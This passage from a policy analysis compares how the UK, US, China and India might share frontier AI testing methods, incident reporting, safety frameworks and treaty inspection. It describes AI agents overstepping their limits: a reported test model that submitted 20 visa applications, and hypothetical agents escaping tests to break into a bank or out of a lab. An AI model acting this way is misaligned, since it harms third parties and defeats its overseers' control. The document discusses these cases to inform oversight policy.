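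The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to strengthen communication on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention an agreement on military decisions or an exchange of testing methods, so it does not confirm what Bessent described. Xi may well have agreed to it, since it resembles the nuclear statement of 2024.

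The table separates what both governments announced in 2026 from what only one of them did.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on AI | Confirmed in the September fact sheet | Announced in May, confirmed in September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Sharing methods of testing models before release | Bessent expected it | Absent from the September list and the Shenzhen account |
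| Human involvement in major military decisions | Announced by Bessent | The Shenzhen account has only a general call for human control |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | The White House says both sides agreed | Official texts still use "AI" |

Competition continued throughout. On the Monday before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In the interview about military AI, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement. Competition and the agreement can coexist as long as neither government thinks that slowing down to keep a person in charge would make it lose a war.

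APEC includes the United States and China but not Britain or India. Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026) reports that APEC's leaders adopted, alongside their main declaration, a text on using digital technologies for jobs and prosperity. It was easier to agree on a statement about employment than one about frontier testing, especially at a meeting where Trump opposed global rules on AI.

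All four countries belong to the G20, whose leaders were due to meet in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expected Trump and Xi to use their fourth meeting of the year to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, the tariff outcome could affect whether officials keep meeting about AI.

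## Which standards the four could share

No document signed by all four governments lets a British official rely on an American test result or requires a Chinese developer to report an escaped AI agent. Companies, researchers and other governments have proposed standards that would do these things. The proposals range from shared testing methods, which don't require anyone to act on the results, to a treaty with inspectors. The table starts with the least demanding proposal and shows what each government would have to change.

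| Proposal | UK | US | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | Very little | Let CAISI share more of its methods | Add tests for dangerous abilities to filing | Give its institute the staff to test frontier models |
| Incident warning and reporting | Pass its planned reporting amendments | Put its new reporting demand into law, with penalties | Cover agents that escape and do harm abroad | Build the incident system its guidelines recommend |
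| Mutual recognition of test results | Decide what a bad result leads to | Publish a threshold, or a test that stands in for it | Accept foreign testers' results | Name a body that can act on a foreign result |
| One company safety framework for several laws | Require one, or accept those written for other laws | Pass a federal law close to the state ones | Make developers publish their plans for frontier risks | Require one, or accept those written for other laws |
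| Treaty with limits and inspection | Make testing compulsory | Accept outside limits on its companies | Let inspectors into its laboratories | Accept limits on models it has yet to build |

### Agreeing how to test

Britain and the United States already work on common methods through NAAIMES, the network of testing institutes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guide, says testers should mark every model's answers by the same criteria but may need to prompt each model differently, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about its abilities. For example, a Chinese model might fail a hacking task when instructed in English but pass it when instructed in Chinese, and a tester worried about attackers would want to know that it can pass.

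The guide covers tests that software can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out agents, attempts to get past safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a novice, and the interpretation of results. It therefore does not cover AISI's simulated attack on a company network, or most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk. AISI says the members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

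*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends regular meetings at which technical experts from each country would explain how they test for hacking, help with weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither country would have to offer anything in return. The meetings would not cover chip exports, limits on Chinese open models or Chinese access to American models.

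A government may copy an excellent test and ignore the result. Chinese officials may also distrust the methods themselves, since NIST (2026) announced that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. But anyone can examine a published method for bias, and the more demanding proposals all depend on common methods. India would be the easiest country to add to the network. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts it among 11 jurisdictions that have set up a testing institute or something similar, so it could join without passing a law.

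### Warning each other about incidents

In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* called for every country to use the same information fields in incident reports and to have a national contact point. It also called for secure channels between them and joint exercises. An Oxford paper on British and European co-operation, *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025), suggested a shared incident registry, with separate handling for very sensitive cases such as cyberattacks on AI companies.

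Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a bank in Mumbai. The company would record the time, the model, the systems affected and the internet addresses the agent was using on the common form. The American contact point would send the form to its Indian counterpart, which would warn the bank and help block the agent. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could carry the same form.

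At present the company would face several deadlines. According to CSIS, the EU's Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California normally allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, but both cut this to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. India's computer emergency team requires organisations to report many cyber incidents within six hours, and these reports come mainly from the victims of attacks.

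In October, the White House task force demanded incident reports after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The task force called reporting a national security obligation but mentioned no penalties, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

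*Coordinated Disclosure* (2024) proposes a warning that would come earlier than an incident report, before anything has gone wrong. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model would tell the government and the defenders who could prepare for it.

Governments have good reasons to keep quiet, however. If an agent got out of a Chinese laboratory through a flaw in Chinese cloud software, a full report would show Washington where to attack. The contact points could instead tell the victim how to recognise and block the agent, without saying how it escaped. This might not work if the agent was using the same flaw against its victims, because Beijing would probably say nothing until it had a patch.

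### Would the others accept a British hacking test?

Under mutual recognition, a government accepts another country's test result instead of repeating the test. Microsoft proposes this for assessments whose requirements and methods are equivalent. The Common Criteria arrangement is a precedent from computer security, and its members include Britain, the United States and India but not China. Members accept certain certificates for products, such as firewalls, that an approved laboratory in another member country has tested.

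Suppose AISI runs its 32-step attack on an unreleased American model, the model completes it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI offers the result to the other three governments.

American officials could use the figure but could not tell AISI whether it crossed their classified threshold. The White House order does not mention sharing assessments with foreign governments. Britain and India have no threshold of their own, and China's pass marks concern forbidden content. The governments could still recognise the measurement and let each country judge the result for itself. The National Security Agency could run AISI's test on models it has already assessed and privately work out which score matches its threshold. Britain could not do the same with the secret American test, so the United States could recognise British results but Britain could not recognise American ones.

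The score also depends on how AISI set up the test and on the exact version of the model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks to keep results comparable over time, and that this understates what they can do. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic supplied under the same name, became the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network, so a certificate for the earlier version would have been misleading.

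Chance can also lead two institutes to opposite verdicts on the same model. Suppose a model is sent to government testers if it has at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten on average has about a 65% chance of being sent, if the attempts are independent. Two institutes that ran identical tests would therefore disagree about 45% of the time. With 30 attempts each, they would still disagree about 8% of the time.

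ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the network by Canada's institute, recommends reporting a range with almost every score. For example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions. To be useful in Washington or New Delhi, AISI's result would need such a range, along with the model's exact version, the token budget, the tools the model had and the number of attempts.

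Developers are another obstacle, because a company may trust AISI with an unreleased model but not want officials elsewhere to read about its weaknesses. ISED distinguishes between what the public, trusted governments and the developer should receive. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) similarly separates what the British and American institutes should give the network from what they should withhold or consider case by case. A testing agreement could specify in advance which governments would get the score, though Washington could still object, as it did in September 2026. This difficulty does not arise with open-weight models, because any institute can download one and repeat the test.

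Finally, a good hacking test contains working methods of attack. ISED warns that publishing such material could help criminals and spoil the test for later models. It would instead share a description of how the testers built and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples. China would then have to trust a test it could not inspect, from an institute that works closely with the American one.

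Both sides could instead keep their tasks secret and run them on the same published models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and several older ones. If their tests ranked the models in the same order, each side would have some evidence that the other's test measured a real ability.

The United States could accept the UK AISI's measurement today and apply its own threshold. India would gain the most, because it has no comparable test, but it also has no rule for what should follow from a bad score. China might compare results on published models, but it would almost certainly reject a foreign judgment on an unreleased Chinese model.

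Any such scheme would also tempt developers to take their models to the most lenient institute. To counter this, Microsoft proposes agreeing on evidence and evaluators' qualifications as well as test methods. Members could also retest a sample of models and stop recognising an institute whose results they could not reproduce.

### One safety framework for several laws

Developers would have less work if one document satisfied every law that requires a safety framework. CSIS found that the four duties shared by the American state bills, from writing a framework to reducing the risks, also appear in the EU's code and in voluntary schemes. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes adding yearly independent audits under common standards, so that an audit for one jurisdiction could count in another.

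The company would have to meet the strictest rule on each point. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, is above the EU's threshold for its heaviest duties (10^25) but below the threshold in California's law (10^26). The company would write a framework for the EU, covering risks such as large-scale manipulation that the American laws leave out. When a later model passed 10^26, the company could use the same document in California with few additions.

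Britain could accept that document too. Developers would then have little new paperwork for the British market, which would partly address Jonathan Reynolds's worry about driving companies away. China's developers already assess their services for the regulator, but they would also have to cover hacking and weapons and publish the results.

The danger is that governments would agree on paperwork and little else. CSIS notes that New York's bill no longer includes a ban on deploying high-risk models. A company might satisfy five laws with one vague document. Audits would help only if the auditors judged companies by the same demanding criteria. Those criteria have become an urgent question in the United States, where officials and company leaders met on 3 December to set deadlines for a nonbinding accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting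 Semafor, reports that developers have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

OpenAI wants "democratic nations" to make their frameworks compatible, which would leave out China. An agreement without China might be easier to negotiate, but it would not cover the developers of the best open-weight models.

### A treaty with inspectors

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. MacCarthy and Schonander describe two ambitious ideas for Washington and Beijing. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to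 define red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity and military escalation.

A treaty might ban the release of any model that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. Inspectors would have to confirm that a company had released the same model they tested. They could do this easily for an open-weight model by comparing the files. For a closed model, they would need continuing access to the company's servers. To rule out a stronger, undeclared model, they would also have to examine records of how the company used its computing power.

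Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present. China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, and it would probably also resist any AI limit that preserved the lead of the countries already ahead.

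Supporters of a treaty can answer that politics may change quickly. Chatham House itself thinks durable rules may emerge only after a crisis, when negotiators would have to use whatever inspection methods already existed. OpenAI suggests that the network of institutes could eventually develop ways for governments to check whether others were applying agreed safeguards. The possibility of a crisis is a good reason to develop those methods now, but it does not make a treaty more likely before one happens.

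### How standards spread without a treaty

A company that must follow a strict rule in one large market often finds it cheaper to follow it everywhere. When the rule is European, this is known as the Brussels effect. Chatham House sees no sign of it in AI yet. CSIS instead attributes the similarity between European and American rules to the many companies, academics and campaign groups that helped to shape both. It notes that the Global South was conspicuously absent.

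The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The AI Act covers models offered in the EU wherever their developers are based, and regulators can designate a model below the usual threshold, which CSIS thinks could apply to DeepSeek. No large Chinese or Indian developer was among the Code's first signatories in August 2025, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. They will be hard to enforce against a company that has no European office and only puts its weights online. Indian models are probably too small to face the heaviest duties.

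American state laws reach less far. The main duties in California's S.B. 53 apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models of that size, from OpenAI and xAI, so Chinese and Indian developers were probably outside the law. The law may still influence them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out S.B. 53 will matter for AI governance worldwide. If California officials decide what an adequate framework contains, American companies may follow the same framework for models they offer in London and Bengaluru, and customers there may come to expect the same of local developers.

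Of these routes, only the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) involves all four countries in writing the text, through their national standards bodies. Its main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, keep records and correct faults. Outside auditors can certify compliance. India's Infosys obtained a certificate in 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, and China has adopted the text as a national standard. But the standard applies to any organisation that uses AI, from a bank to a frontier laboratory, and contains no hacking test or limit on release, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model.

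ISO standards also usually take years to write, while UK AISI has to replace its tests within months. In October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* offered a faster start. AISI will work with developers on voluntary practices that could later inform formal standards. Chinese and Indian companies would have the most influence if they took part at that stage, before the text reached ISO.

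### Letting countries experiment

Countries could also agree on the wrong common rule. CSIS describes American states as test beds, since legislators can eventually compare results from Illinois, which requires outside evaluation, with those from California, which does not. Countries with different rules could learn from one another in the same way. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments know too little about how AI will develop to choose detailed rules now. They would rather give regulators more expertise, better information and definitions that are easy to update. A worldwide rule written in 2023 would probably have measured danger by training computation, which has proved a poor measure.

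This argument works well when a country's mistake harms only itself. If India's two-hour deadline for removing morphed images leads platforms to delete too much, Indian users suffer and other governments can learn from it. The argument works badly for the release of dangerous models, because if one country lets a developer publish a model that can break into hospitals, hospitals in the other three are exposed the same day, however careful their own governments have been. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that overly strict rules could push development towards countries with less oversight.

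The four countries could therefore keep different rules on labels and takedowns and still agree on a minimum test before anyone publishes a model's weights. They would also learn more from their different laws if they counted incidents the same way. If Britain recorded every escaped AI agent and California recorded only those that caused serious harm, nobody could tell from the totals which law had worked better.
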